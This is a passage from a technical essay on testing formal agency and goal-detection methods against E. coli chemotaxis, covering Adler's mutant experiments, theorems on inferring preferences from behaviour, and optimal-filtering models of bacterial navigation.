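*Agents and Devices* and MEG need data only on a system's behaviour, so recorded tracks of swimming bacteria or crawling worms would be enough, provided the analyst also has a model of the surroundings. For MEG, the model must be good enough to simulate how other ways of moving would have turned out. In a chemical gradient of known shape, this simulation requires only ordinary physics. The version of the belief-based approach in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) would also belong in this group, because it interprets only a system's external behaviour.

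*Discovering Agents* requires an experimenter to intervene by changing what an organism's movements achieve, then give it time to adapt. Placing it in a new gradient is not enough. For example, a microscope that follows a worm could control a heater so that crawling one way warms the worm on some days and cools it on others. Worms learn, so they might adapt within their lifetimes. The rule that a bacterium follows changes mainly through evolution, so the experimenter would first have to decide whether evolution counts as part of the system, as with the thermostat and its designers.

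Biehl and Virgo's method requires a system's internal states and the rules by which they change. *E. coli* is one of very few organisms for which biologists can come close to supplying both, by describing the reactions that connect its receptors to its motors. The worm's connection map is too incomplete for this, so for now researchers could try the method only on simplified models of its circuits.

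## What would count as the right answer

To calibrate a method on *E. coli*, researchers need an answer to set beside its output. Biologists can supply most of the chemistry, but a list of reactions has no entry for the cell's goal. Someone has to choose a rule that leads from the mechanism to the goal, and there are at least four candidates. The goal might be:

- what the mechanism computes and acts on, such as whether its receptors are binding more sugar than a few seconds ago;
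- the effect that natural selection favoured, meaning whatever the mechanism did that helped the cell's ancestors leave more descendants;
- the outcome that the organism reaches robustly when conditions vary;
- nothing in the organism at all, because goals belong to an observer's description.

For the third candidate, Desmond's draft paper *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* (2023) takes two measures of robustness from the biologist Daniel McShea. Plasticity is the tendency to reach the same end state from different starting positions. Persistence is the tendency to reach it despite disturbances along the way.

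When a wild bacterium swims up a sugar gradient, its receptors bind more sugar, it gets fed and it ends up where the sugar is, so its behavior seems to fit all of the first three candidates. To find out which one a method has detected, an experimenter has to create conditions in which these outcomes don't all occur together.

### Sugar that a cell cannot use

The biochemist Julius Adler did so in 1969, although he was asking a different question. Many biologists then believed that bacteria sense the energy they get from a chemical, not the chemical itself. Adler filled a thin glass tube with a solution of one chemical, pushed it into a suspension of swimming bacteria and left it there for an hour. He then washed the outside, spread the contents on a plate and counted the colonies the next day to find out how many cells had swum in. Lecuit's lecture course at the Collège de France, *Cellular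 Motility*, reproduces much of Adler's article.

Two of Adler's mutant strains lacked the three enzymes that *E. coli* needs to break down the sugar galactose, but both still swam into the galactose tubes in large numbers. The bacteria ignored glycerol, although it feeds them well. About 194,000 cells entered a tube of the amino acid serine, but none responded to pyruvate, which the cell makes from serine and readily burns. Other mutants metabolised a particular attractant normally but ignored it. Adler concluded that metabolism is neither required nor sufficient for attraction, and that the cell detects the chemicals themselves through at least five kinds of receptor.

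Later work undermined part of this conclusion. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, report that other researchers saw *E. coli* swim towards glycerol at concentrations like Adler's. There is also evidence that metabolism influences its response to proline and succinate. The cell has to use oxygen to swim towards it. *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, a modelling paper from 2013, suggests that metabolism-based mechanisms may work alongside the receptors Adler studied. The galactose result still holds, but "receptor binding" would be the wrong answer for the whole cell because it does not account for the response to oxygen.

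The four candidates give different answers for a mutant that swims towards galactose it cannot digest.

| Candidate | The mutant's goal | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | More binding at the galactose receptor | The reactions between receptors and motors |
| Selected effect | Food, which galactose no longer provides | The reproductive success of its ancestors |
| Robust outcome | Being where galactose is most concentrated | Where cells gather after someone moves them or changes their surroundings |
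| Observer's description | Whichever goal suits the observer's purpose | How useful each description is |

The table omits reproduction because it is a second answer under "selected effect". Selection favoured the mechanism because it brought food, and food mattered because well-fed cells divided more often. Food and reproduction are both correct answers, and a researcher who wants only one must decide where in this chain to stop.

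The third candidate, robustness, depends on which disturbances the experimenter tries. Adler found that chemically similar attractants compete. If someone floods the dish with a chemical similar to galactose, the cells should have trouble finding the galactose, even though they find it easily after being moved or turned around. We would expect this failure if the cells' goal were more binding, but not if it were being where galactose is. Researchers who adopt robustness as their ground truth should therefore list the disturbances before they run the method, because otherwise they can defend almost any answer by leaving out the disturbances under which it fails.

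### Can one answer be objectively right?

Wentworth thinks the first candidate can give a definite answer, at least about how a system models the world. He starts with a seismologist with several unreliable earthquake sensors, who gives each sensor one score for going off and another for staying silent, then adds up the scores. Without knowing it, the seismologist is using naive Bayes, a statistical model in which one hidden cause affects all the sensors and the sensors make their errors independently. Each score corresponds to the log of a likelihood ratio, and the total corresponds to the log odds of an earthquake.

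More generally, suppose a system turns readings *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on into an output *f*. It contains a naive Bayes model if there are functions that satisfy this equation for every combination of readings:

G(*f*(*x*)) = c + g₁(*x*₁) + g₂(*x*₂) + …

Here c is the prior, each g is the evidence from one sensor, and G translates the output into a belief. Only some systems satisfy the equation. For example, suppose a device has two sensors and outputs 1 when exactly one of them goes off, and 0 otherwise. The right-hand sides for "both" and "neither" add up to the same total as those for "only the first" and "only the second". Regardless of any observer's opinion, G must therefore be the same for both outputs, so the output would convey nothing about the hidden cause.

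Wentworth expects cells to approximate Bayesian reasoning because evolution tends to produce systems whose information processing is close to optimal, and optimal reasoning about a world of causes and effects is approximately Bayesian. Equations like this one also give us a way to check. He concludes that it is sometimes possible to state objectively which model of the world a system uses.

This leaves three gaps. A reader pointed out that if G and every g are constants, the equation has a solution for any system. Wentworth agreed that he needed an extra assumption to rule this out but said he was not yet sure which one. A system may also satisfy the equations of more than one model, as Virgo and colleagues' counting machine does. And the equation concerns only beliefs, so even a unique solution would not identify a goal.

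Another reader replied with Dennett's intentional stance, under which *E. coli* has no single true set of wants, and different ascriptions may have different advantages, with none clearly best. Modeling a person as an agent predicts surprisingly well, but so does modeling the person and their phone as one agent. Wentworth answered that fewer descriptions work than this suggests. In fluid physics, the average density and momentum of each small region are enough to predict the same quantities a moment later. If physicists add finer statistics or leave out some regions, the quantities they track are no longer enough to predict their own later values. He expects descriptions of humans as agents to be self-contained in the same way, although he had not shown it.

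Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue for a more general kind of relativity. They take agency to have four conditions, and claim that nobody can judge any of them without making a prior choice:

- An agent has a boundary, but an observer can draw the boundary of a person holding a stick with or without the stick.
- It originates its own actions, but whether a causal model shows this depends on which variables the analyst put in.
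- It has a goal, but one can describe a rock as aiming to roll downhill, so the analyst needs some principle for dismissing empty goals.
- It adapts, but a fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive only if a change of output counts as adaptation.

They call these choices a reference frame and conclude that a system has agency only relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

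The fourth choice clearly matters for *E. coli*, whose rule for tumbling stays much the same throughout its life. The claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is harder to accept. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two people who agree on the frame can still discover that a speedometer is broken. Abel and colleagues themselves say that frames might be chosen by their predictive or explanatory power, which would make some better than others.

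Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. They argue that behavioural scores don't distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese gets the same MEG score of zero as a mouse wandering about. Adding a condition to a goal also produces a different goal, and they see no general way to tell the two apart. For example, the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger. They also argue that the calculations become intractable once several agents respond to each other.

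Adler's experiments partly answer the point about granularity. "Galactose" and "galactose the cell can digest" differ by one condition, and the mutants separate them. Rajcic and Søgaard ask which part the mouse would go for if someone separated the cheese from its proteins, and biologists can often run that sort of experiment. But they are right that experiments can't settle every case. Aspartate and α-methylaspartate act on the same receptor, so nothing in the cell's steering distinguishes wanting aspartate from wanting either chemical.

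### Whether biology needs goals

Biologists have a version of this dispute without AI. In 2025 James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, and Richard Gawne criticised the idea of "biological agency", according to which every organism has a capacity for goal-directed activity. Ball's *A response to 'Biological agency'* quotes the main steps of their argument. A goal can explain behaviour only if researchers can link it to something detectable other than the behaviour's outcome. Otherwise the explanation is circular. We would be saying that a cell swam to sugar because sugar was its goal, when our only evidence for that goal is that it swam there. DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that anything except natural selection can provide the link. If nothing else can, an organism's goals are the outcomes that enhance its fitness, and being goal-directed just means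 being adapted. On this view, which is the second candidate, agency has nothing left to explain.

Philip Ball, a science writer, grants that the point about circularity is good but thinks DiFrisco and Gawne have made a category error. For him, agency is a phenomenon that needs explaining, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice, and doesn't compete with natural selection. Selection gave foxes the habit of chasing hares, but knowing this doesn't let us predict which way a hare will turn, or whether a fox with cubs to look after will give chase at all. To predict that, we need to know how the animal sets and weighs its goals. The brain circuits that do this can be detected whether or not the fox catches the hare.

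Ball extends this to phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and describes a phage as pursuing its host much as a fox pursues a hare. This is a poor example, because phages cannot propel themselves and only drift into bacteria. Inferring pursuit from a film of the two would be the kind of false attribution that calibration is meant to catch.

On bacteria, though, the evidence favours Ball. Researchers can detect and study a cell's receptors without looking at where the cell ends up, so receptors meet the condition that DiFrisco and Gawne set. DiFrisco and Gawne could reply that a receptor is just a mechanism and that the word "goal" adds nothing. DiFrisco says much the same in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), where he calls talk of organisms' decisions a convenient shorthand for the operation of a mechanism. Ball, who wrote that essay, concedes that a proper theory of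 agency does not yet exist, and lists how to measure agency among the questions it would have to answer.

### Behaviour and simplicity do not fix a goal

Even if a bacterium has one true goal, observing its behaviour may not reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a theorem about this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were concerned with humans, but the central part of the theorem applies to anything that follows a policy.

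They split a system into two parts. The reward function *R* gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the system's competence and biases. An observer sees only the policy π. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the policy if *p*(*R*) = π.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Such a planner seems contrived, and scientists normally reject contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Suppose a bacterium always runs when the concentration rises and tumbles when it falls. Three of the compatible explanations are:

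- It values nothing and follows this rule regardless.
- It values running after a rise and tumbling after a fall for their own sake, and always takes the action it values most at that moment.
- It disvalues exactly those actions, and always takes the action it values least.

A short program can build any of these pairs from the policy. Applying *p* to *R* always gives back the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. These three strange pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations available.

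Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Say the sensible explanation is that a cell values sugar and pursues it competently. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back before planning, we get a cell that hates sugar and plans as badly as it can. This second description predicts identical behaviour and is only slightly longer. MEG's equal scores for liking and avoiding cheese are an example of this problem. More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the system does in every situation.

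The result has two limits. First, "slightly longer" depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Second, they argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation of a human is much more complex than the strange ones. They reason that it would have to specify every human bias, down to why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The sensible explanation of a bacterium would probably have far less to specify, so it might be almost as short as the strange ones, but choosing the simplest explanation still would not pick it out.

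The only solution is to add assumptions about what goals a system is likely to have or how rational it is, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The formal methods already contain some, such as MEG's optional correction for systems that do worse than chance.

### What access to the mechanism adds

Wentworth's answer to such problems was to look inside the system. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong considers how far that would help. Black-box knowledge is knowing what a system does in every situation, and white-box knowledge is knowing the algorithm inside it. Structured white-box knowledge also includes labels for the algorithm's parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". Armstrong argues that favouring simplicity works well for inferring an algorithm from behaviour, but not for inferring the labels from an algorithm. One could swap "beliefs"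 and "preferences" without changing the structure of a diagram of the parts. One could also expand the action selector until it contains nearly everything and the other two parts merely pass information along. This labelling is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't have to specify where one part ends and the next begins.

Armstrong again proposes adding assumptions, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. This assumption could give the wrong answer for the bacterium. The phosphate signal to its motors changes within a fraction of a second, while the methyl groups on its receptors change over seconds or minutes. The assumption would therefore classify the methyl groups as the cell's preferences, although they are its memory and so much closer to a belief.

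Access to the mechanism therefore gets around only part of the theorem. As Wentworth pointed out, it settles what the cell would do in untried conditions. It also lets researchers change one part at a time, as with Adler's mutants. A mutation that disables one receptor makes the cell ignore one attractant or a few similar ones, but it still pursues the rest. Damage to a later stage that all the receptors share leaves a cell that swims well but pursues nothing. These results suggest a physical boundary between what the cell pursues (*R*) and how it pursues it (*p*), though the chemistry is also consistent with a cell that hates sugar and plans badly. People reject that reading because they assume that a cell's working machinery serves the cell's goals.

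Removing a part to infer what it is for has also worked poorly on a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

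They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need and another did not, but a neuroscientist might have mistaken them for transistors specific to a game such as Donkey Kong. An analysis of the wiring was similarly misleading, because it sorted the transistors into several types when the chip has only one physical type. The methods found real structure in the data but did not come close to explaining how the chip processes information.

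If the only evidence for a "galactose receptor" came from mutants, inferring that it exists could be the same kind of mistake as inferring a "Donkey Kong transistor". Adler's competition experiments provide a separate check, because only similar chemicals interfere with each other.

Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods of analysis on complex systems with known ground truth, which makes their study the closest precedent for calibrating agency measures on organisms. They could judge methods firmly on a processor because nobody disputes what a good explanation of one looks like. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, an article on how to study brains, calls it crucial that the answer was known beforehand and could be drawn as a flow chart. Biologists can draw a similar chart of the bacterium's chemistry, but not of its goal. So if a method fails on *E. coli*, its defenders can blame the choice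 of ground truth, which they could not do with the processor.

### What a calibration can test

Researchers can limit that excuse by stating in advance which ground truth they accept, because each one makes different results count as errors.

If a cell's goal is what its mechanism computes, a method should attribute the same goal to normal cells and to mutants that cannot digest galactose. "Food" would be the wrong answer for both. Researchers could fully calibrate a method by counting such errors across many strains and chemicals.

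If the goal is the selected effect, "food" is right for both, but the mutants' tracks alone are not enough to infer this. The test would then be how often the goal inferred from behaviour matches what selection favoured. Mutants and indigestible attractants would provide cases where the two differ.

If the goal is a robust outcome, researchers can give the method data from some disturbances and hold back the data from others. A correct attribution should predict where the cells gather under the held-back disturbances.

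If goals belong to the observer's description, an attribution cannot name the wrong goal, but it can still predict badly. Researchers who accept Abel and colleagues' argument could fix a frame, check that different teams get the same result within it, then change the frame and report how much the result changes. The result for the thermostat, for example, changed with the choice of device family. Those who agree with Rajcic and Søgaard could still test whether attributing a goal to a cell predicts its behaviour in a new gradient better than a rule without one.

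Mutant bacteria that swim but do not gather around attractants are a useful test on almost any view. In 1967 Adler and two colleagues isolated 40 such mutants of *E. coli*. The one they studied most closely grew normally, swam at random, and did not respond to oxygen, glucose or any of the three amino acids they tried. In a tracking experiment from 1972, a normal bacterium made 26 separate runs in 29.5 seconds, while a mutant of this kind swam faster and made only one run in the 7.2 seconds of its track. A method that treated straight swimming as a sign of purpose would rate the mutant higher. Someone who holds the selected-effect view could argue that the mutant still has the goal of finding food but is broken, as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. On the other three views, a method that attributes sugar-seeking to the mutant is wrong.

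## Bacterial navigation as optimal estimation and control

Physicists have asked since the 1970s how well a swimmer the size of *E. coli* could possibly navigate. They choose an objective, such as climbing a gradient as fast as possible, derive the best strategy for it, and compare that strategy with the real cell's. Agency detection works in reverse, inferring the objective from the behaviour or mechanism. It can succeed only if different objectives lead to different strategies, and the physicists' results help show whether they do.

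### From receptor to motor

An *E. coli* cell swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a run. When motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles. *Adaptation and Optimal Chemotactic Strategy for E. Coli* (Strong, Freedman and colleagues, 1997) takes its figures from the classic tracking experiments. Without a chemical gradient, a run lasts about 0.85 seconds on average and a tumble about 0.15 seconds. Collisions with water molecules also turn the cell as it swims, so it loses its original direction after about three seconds even if it never tumbles. The cell cannot steer and can only change how soon it tumbles.

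The cell is also too short to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably, which is why it tracks changes over time. Its receptors sit in large clusters. As Frank, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Single-array measurements reveal non-uniform, mosaic-like chemosensory arrays in bacteria*, describe them, thousands of receptors of different kinds act together on the enzymes attached to them. The chain from receptor to motor has four steps:

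1. Attractant molecules bind to the receptors, which reduces the activity of an attached enzyme, the kinase CheA.
2. CheA normally attaches phosphate groups to a small messenger protein, CheY, and another protein, CheZ, removes them. When CheA becomes less active, the amount of CheY carrying phosphate falls.
3. CheY with phosphate makes the motors more likely to turn clockwise. With less of it, the cell tumbles less often and its runs get longer.
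4. Over the next several seconds, the enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors faster than the enzyme CheB removes them. The extra methyl groups raise CheA's activity back to its resting level.

The methyl groups therefore record the concentration of the last several seconds. CheA's activity is low if the present concentration is above that record and high if it is below. Biologists summarise all this in a standard model with three equations:

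*a* = 1 / (1 + exp(*f*))

*f* = *N* (log *L* − α*m* + constant)

d*m*/d*t* = *F*(*a*)

Here *a* is the fraction of receptors in the active state, *L* is the concentration of attractant and *m* is the average number of methyl groups per receptor. The quantity *f* is the difference in free energy between the active and inactive states. *N* is the number of receptors that switch together, estimated at 6 to 20, and α is a constant. The feedback function *F* is positive when activity is below its resting level and negative when it is above, so activity returns to that level at any steady concentration. Because the model contains the logarithm of *L*, a rise from 10 to 11 units has the same effect as a rise from 100 to 110.

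Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured this response in single cells. They attached fluorescent tags to CheY and CheZ, which exchange energy when the two proteins are close together and so reveal how active CheA is. They fixed cells to glass in a steady concentration of α-methylaspartate, then raised or lowered the concentration by 10%, ten times in each direction. The size of the change in activity *t* seconds after a step followed this curve:

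*K*(*t*) = *G* (1 − exp(−*t*/τ₁)) exp(−*t*/τ₂)

For the typical cell among 442, the gain *G* was 1.73 and the recovery time τ₂ was 9.9 seconds. Earlier experiments with a faster method found a rise time τ₁ of about 0.05 seconds, so the kinase responds almost at once and then takes about ten seconds to recover. Memory was shorter, about four seconds, in experiments that measured the motor's rotation in cells tethered to glass by one flagellum.

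### The best rule for a noisy sensor

Strong and colleagues took the cell's objective to be the fastest average climb in a steady, uniform gradient. They first supposed that the cell senses its heading perfectly. The best rule is then to keep any heading within about 90 degrees of straight up the gradient, which means running while the concentration rises and tumbling when it falls. A more selective cell would climb more slowly, because each tumble takes time and sends the cell off at random, as often down the gradient as up. A cell following the best rule would spend about a tenth of its time tumbling. Real cells tumble for close to that fraction of the time, although the measurement comes from cells that had no gradient to sense.

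When sensing is very noisy, the cell has to average its readings. Strong and colleagues derived the best weight to give to a change in concentration that happened *t* seconds ago. Leaving out a correction for the first few thousandths of a second, it is:

weight(*t*) = exp(−*t*/*T*) − exp(−(2*D* + *r*)*t*)

*D* measures how quickly collisions turn the cell, *r* is its tumble rate, and *T* is a long averaging time that increases as the signal weakens. The weight rises from zero over about a second and then slowly falls. The cell should tumble whenever the weighted sum drops below a threshold.

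The predictions partly match the behavior of real cells. Tethered cells show the predicted feature at about one second, but Strong and colleagues obtained this agreement by putting the observed tumble rate into the formula. They calculate that the best tumble rate is about 0.37 per second, while the observed rate is 1.2. Cells in a uniform solution of serine make runs about three times as long, which would remove the discrepancy, but aspartate does not have this effect. The optimal memory for weak signals is also longer than the four or five seconds found in experiments. Strong and colleagues argue that a longer memory would improve the climb very little and be hard to build.

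They also conclude that the best strategy contains no deliberate randomness. Under this strategy, all the variation in run lengths should come from noise in the input. But experiments on tethered cells suggest that each motor switches at random and the input only changes the rate. A method that assumes agents act optimally apart from occasional mistakes would count some of this switching as mistakes.

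Mattingly and colleagues confirmed in 2021 that the typical cell tumbles too often to climb as fast as possible in liquid. But they point out that frequent tumbling may be best in semi-solid agar, where a cell has to turn to escape from dead ends. That is plausible, but anyone can rescue an optimality model by proposing a different natural environment. Strong and colleagues suggested a better test. Cells differ in how quickly collisions turn them, and if each cell tunes its behaviour to this, its tumble rate should be roughly proportional to how quickly collisions turn it. A fixed rule that happens to suit the average cell would not produce this pattern.

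### Receptor activity as a belief

Strong and colleagues compared the cell's behaviour with an optimal strategy. Nakamura and Kobayashi (2020), in *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering*, instead compared the equations. They simplified the world to a line along which a cell swims either up or down the gradient and changes direction at random. The cell gets a noisy reading *Y* of the logarithm of the concentration. Let *Z* be the probability, given all the readings so far, that the cell is heading down. The theory of optimal filtering gives the rule for updating it:

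d*Z*/d*t* = −*R* (*Z* − *p*) − *K* *Z* (1 − *Z*) d*Y*/d*t*

The first term is a prediction. Earlier readings go out of date because the cell may have turned since, so *Z* drifts back at rate *R* towards *p*, the long-run share of time the cell spends heading down. The second term is the evidence from the newest reading, and a rise in concentration lowers *Z*. The best value of the gain *K* is 2*vg*/σ, where *v* is the swimming speed, *g* the steepness of the gradient and σ the intensity of the noise.

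Nakamura and Kobayashi then rewrote this rule in terms of log odds. Let θ be the log of the odds that the cell is heading up, and collect the effect of the prediction term in a new variable, μ. The rule becomes:

*Z* = 1 / (1 + exp(θ))

θ = *K* (log *L* + noise) − κμ + constant

dμ/d*t* = −(*R*/κ) (*Z* − *p*) / (*Z* (1 − *Z*))

Apart from the noise, these equations have the same form as the standard biochemical model, so each chemical quantity has a counterpart in the filter.

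| In the cell | In the optimal filter |
|---|---|
| Receptor activity, *a* | Probability that the cell is heading down, *Z* |
| Free-energy difference, *f* | Log odds that it is heading up, θ |
| Methylation level, *m* | Prediction term, μ |
| Number of receptors that switch together, *N* | Gain on new evidence, *K* |
| Feedback function, *F*(*a*) | Rule for changing μ |

For example, if the gain is 6 and up and down start out equally likely, a sudden 10% rise in concentration multiplies the odds of "up" by 1.1⁶, or about 1.8, and lowers *Z* from 0.50 to 0.36. In the biochemical model with *N* = 6, the same rise lowers receptor activity from 0.50 to 0.36 before methylation changes. Receptor activity therefore corresponds to the estimate, and methylation corrects for out-of-date evidence.

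The filter also predicts the shape of the feedback function *F*, which biologists can measure but cannot yet derive from the chemistry. Nakamura and Kobayashi fitted the prediction to measurements by adjusting two parameters. The fitted curve matches the measured shape, with a gentle slope at intermediate receptor activity and a steep fall when nearly all the receptors are active.

The fitted numbers are less convincing. They give an *R* of about 0.034 per second, but the optimal value for a cell that tumbles at the observed rate is between 0.3 and 1. The real cell therefore discounts old evidence about 10 to 30 times too slowly. Nakamura and Kobayashi offer three explanations: cells may tumble less in the wild, *N* may be larger than the 6 they assumed, or evolution may have optimised the network's structure but not its exact settings. Taking *N* = 20 would raise *R* only to about 0.11,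 so a larger *N* is not enough by itself to explain the gap.

The fit also gives *p* = 0.28, which Nakamura and Kobayashi interpret as a prior expectation that the cell is probably swimming up the gradient. If this expectation were correct, a cell in their one-dimensional model would advance up the gradient at 44% of its swimming speed. The cells that Mattingly and colleagues measured in shallow gradients advanced at less than 10% of theirs.

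An incorrect prior or gain does not necessarily make the cell navigate badly. Nakamura and Kobayashi simulated filters whose gain did not suit their surroundings, and these still gave reliable estimates whenever the signal was clearer than the one their gain was designed for. A low gain worked moderately well almost everywhere, while a high gain worked much better with clear signals and worse with weak ones.

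### Adding an objective

A filter only produces estimates. To derive what the cell should do with them, Nakamura and Kobayashi (2021), in *Optimal sensing and control of run-and-tumble chemotaxis*, added a utility function. It rewards progress up the gradient and charges a cost for controlling the tumble rate:

utility = E[ ∫ exp(−γ*t*) *vX* d*t* ] − cost/β

*X* is +1 when the cell heads up and −1 when it heads down, γ sets how heavily the calculation discounts the future, and a larger β gives the control cost less weight. This cost is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the cell's pattern of tumbles from its default dynamics, the pattern it would follow without control. Nakamura and Kobayashi assume that default tumbles occur at a constant average rate *R*₀. They chose this default because it is the simplest and least predictable. The cost also guarantees that the solution's tumble rate is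 always positive.

They did not assume that the cell uses a filter. They allowed the tumble rate to depend on the whole history of readings in any way, and proved that, when the concentration rises exponentially along the line, the best strategy needs only the current value of *Z*:

*R*\*(*Z*) = *R*₀ exp( −β′ (*Z* − ½) *V*′(*Z*) )

Here β′ is a rescaled β, and *V*′ is the rate at which the cell's prospects change as *Z* increases. Prospects get worse as "down" becomes more likely, so *V*′ is negative. The cell should tumble more often than the default when it is probably heading down and less often when it is probably heading up. If β′*V*′ were −4 throughout, for instance, the rate would be 2.7 times the default at *Z* = 0.75 and 0.37 times the default at *Z* = 0.25. (MEG, the goal-directedness score of MacDermott and colleagues, relies on similar exponential policies, with uniformly random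 action as the default.)

The strategy thus has two separate parts, an estimate and a rule for acting on it. A clearer signal hardly changes the rule, and makes the cell respond more strongly only because *Z* moves closer to 0 or 1. In the real cell, the receptor cluster, which produces the activity *a*, corresponds to the estimate, and the path through CheY to the motors, which turns *a* into a tumble rate, corresponds to the rule. This is close to Biehl and Virgo's requirement that an agent have an internal state that matches a belief and an output that is optimal for that belief.

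Including control also improves the fit to the measured feedback function. The measured curve is lopsided, and the control rule produces this asymmetry without the special adjustments that the filter alone needed. But two discrepancies remain. The formula for the feedback is zero only at *Z* = ½, because both directions are equally likely in advance for a cell on this line, whereas measured receptor activity settles at about 0.3. The fitted default rate is 0.023 tumbles per second, or one every 43 seconds, while real cells tumble about once a second.

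The fit also does not test the objective directly, because Nakamura and Kobayashi assumed an objective that rewards progress up the gradient. They compared the methylation feedback with experiment, and that feedback belongs mainly to the filter. They could not compare the control rule with measurements of the motor, because their model treats tumbles as instantaneous and the measurements record how long the motor turns each way. The evidence that receptor activity works like a belief is therefore stronger than the evidence that the tumble rate serves this utility function.

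### How much information the cell uses

Mattingly and colleagues avoided assuming any particular filter. In their 2021 study they asked how fast any run-and-tumble swimmer could climb, given the rate at which it gets information. The relevant signal is the fractional rate at which the concentration is changing at that moment. For shallow gradients, they derived this limit:

climbing speed / swimming speed ≤ *B* √( *I* ln 2 / (12*D*) )

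*I* is the information rate in bits per second, and *D* again measures how quickly collisions turn the cell. *B* depends on how the cell runs and tumbles, and was 0.53 for a typical cell.

Measuring *I* is difficult because a cell creates its own signal by moving. Even a cell that ignored its receptors would show a correlation between its movements and the concentration changes it met. Mattingly and colleagues therefore counted only the information that flows from the signal to CheA, using a measure called transfer entropy. They combined three sets of measurements:

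- They tracked cells swimming in a uniform concentration to find how often and how quickly their direction changes. In a shallow gradient the cells move in nearly the same way, so this gives the signals they would meet.
- They measured the kinase's response to small steps in concentration, as described above.
- They recorded the kinase's random fluctuations in 262 cells at a constant concentration. These had a standard deviation of 0.092, on a scale where full activity is 1, and lasted about 12 seconds.

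The information rate was 0.22 bits per second multiplied by the square of the gradient's steepness, expressed as the fractional change in concentration per millimetre. If the concentration rises by about 20% per millimetre, the cell gets only 0.009 bits per second. It would need about one bit per second to determine before each tumble whether it was heading up or down the gradient.

Mattingly and colleagues then measured climbing speed directly, using more than 100,000 seconds of tracks in each of four gradients. Speed was proportional to the gradient, rising by 4.3 micrometres per second for each 1 mm⁻¹ of steepness, which gives just under 1 micrometre per second in the 20% gradient. Comparing the two sets of results, they found that cells climb at 66% (± 5 percentage points) of the maximum speed possible with the information in their kinases.

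A simplified calculation shows how so little information can be useful. If a cell got 0.01 bits about its direction on each run, the best possible guess would be right about 56% of the time. A cell that guessed this well would often tumble at the wrong moment, but over hundreds of runs the small advantage would add up to steady progress.

Some of the shortfall from 100% is unavoidable because the best response would depend only on how the concentration is changing at each instant, but a real cell has to compare readings over time. *Utility of information in chemotaxis*, a conference abstract, points out that the analysis covers only weak signals and leaves out how a cell's response changes the signals it receives next.

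### How much information the cell loses

The 66% figure takes the information in the kinases as given. To find out how much information was available in the first place, the same group compared the kinase with an ideal sensor that registers every attractant molecule arriving at the receptor cluster (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024, *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*). Even this sensor makes errors, because molecules arrive at random. Howard Berg and Edward Purcell worked out the resulting limit on accuracy in 1977 and argued that bacteria come close to it.

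At a concentration of 1 micromolar, about 120,000 molecules of aspartate reach the cluster each second. Mattingly and colleagues calculated how well the ideal sensor could infer the current change in concentration from these arrivals, and how well anyone could infer it from the activity of CheA. In very shallow gradients, the ratio of the two information rates is:

*I*(kinase) / *I*(arrivals) = 1 / (1 + √(γr/γa))²

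The quantities γr and γa are the signal-to-noise ratios of the arriving molecules and of the kinase. With the values measured at 1 micromolar, γr is about 53 times γa, so the kinase carries about 1.5% of the available information. Mattingly and colleagues report 1.4%, the best case among the three concentrations they tested. In the steepest gradient they considered, the share rose to about 10%, because even a poor sensor can detect a strong signal, and a perfect one has little more information to gain from it. Mattingly and colleagues also estimate that, although cells vary, even a cell at the 95th percentile would be only about five times closer to the limit.

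The noise responsible comes from inside the cell. *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals* (*Nature Physics*, 8 January 2026) reports that slow fluctuations in the kinase are much larger than those that randomly arriving molecules would cause.

This contradicts a view that biophysicists had held for almost 50 years. Mattingly and colleagues trace the mistake to Berg and Purcell's assumption that a cell has to determine the direction of the gradient within a single run. Real runs are just long enough for an ideal sensor to do this, so cells seemed to be nearly perfect sensors. But a cell can climb the gradient without reliably determining its direction on any one run. In simulations, cells made progress when the arriving molecules gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.15, although Berg and Purcell's condition required more than 5.3.

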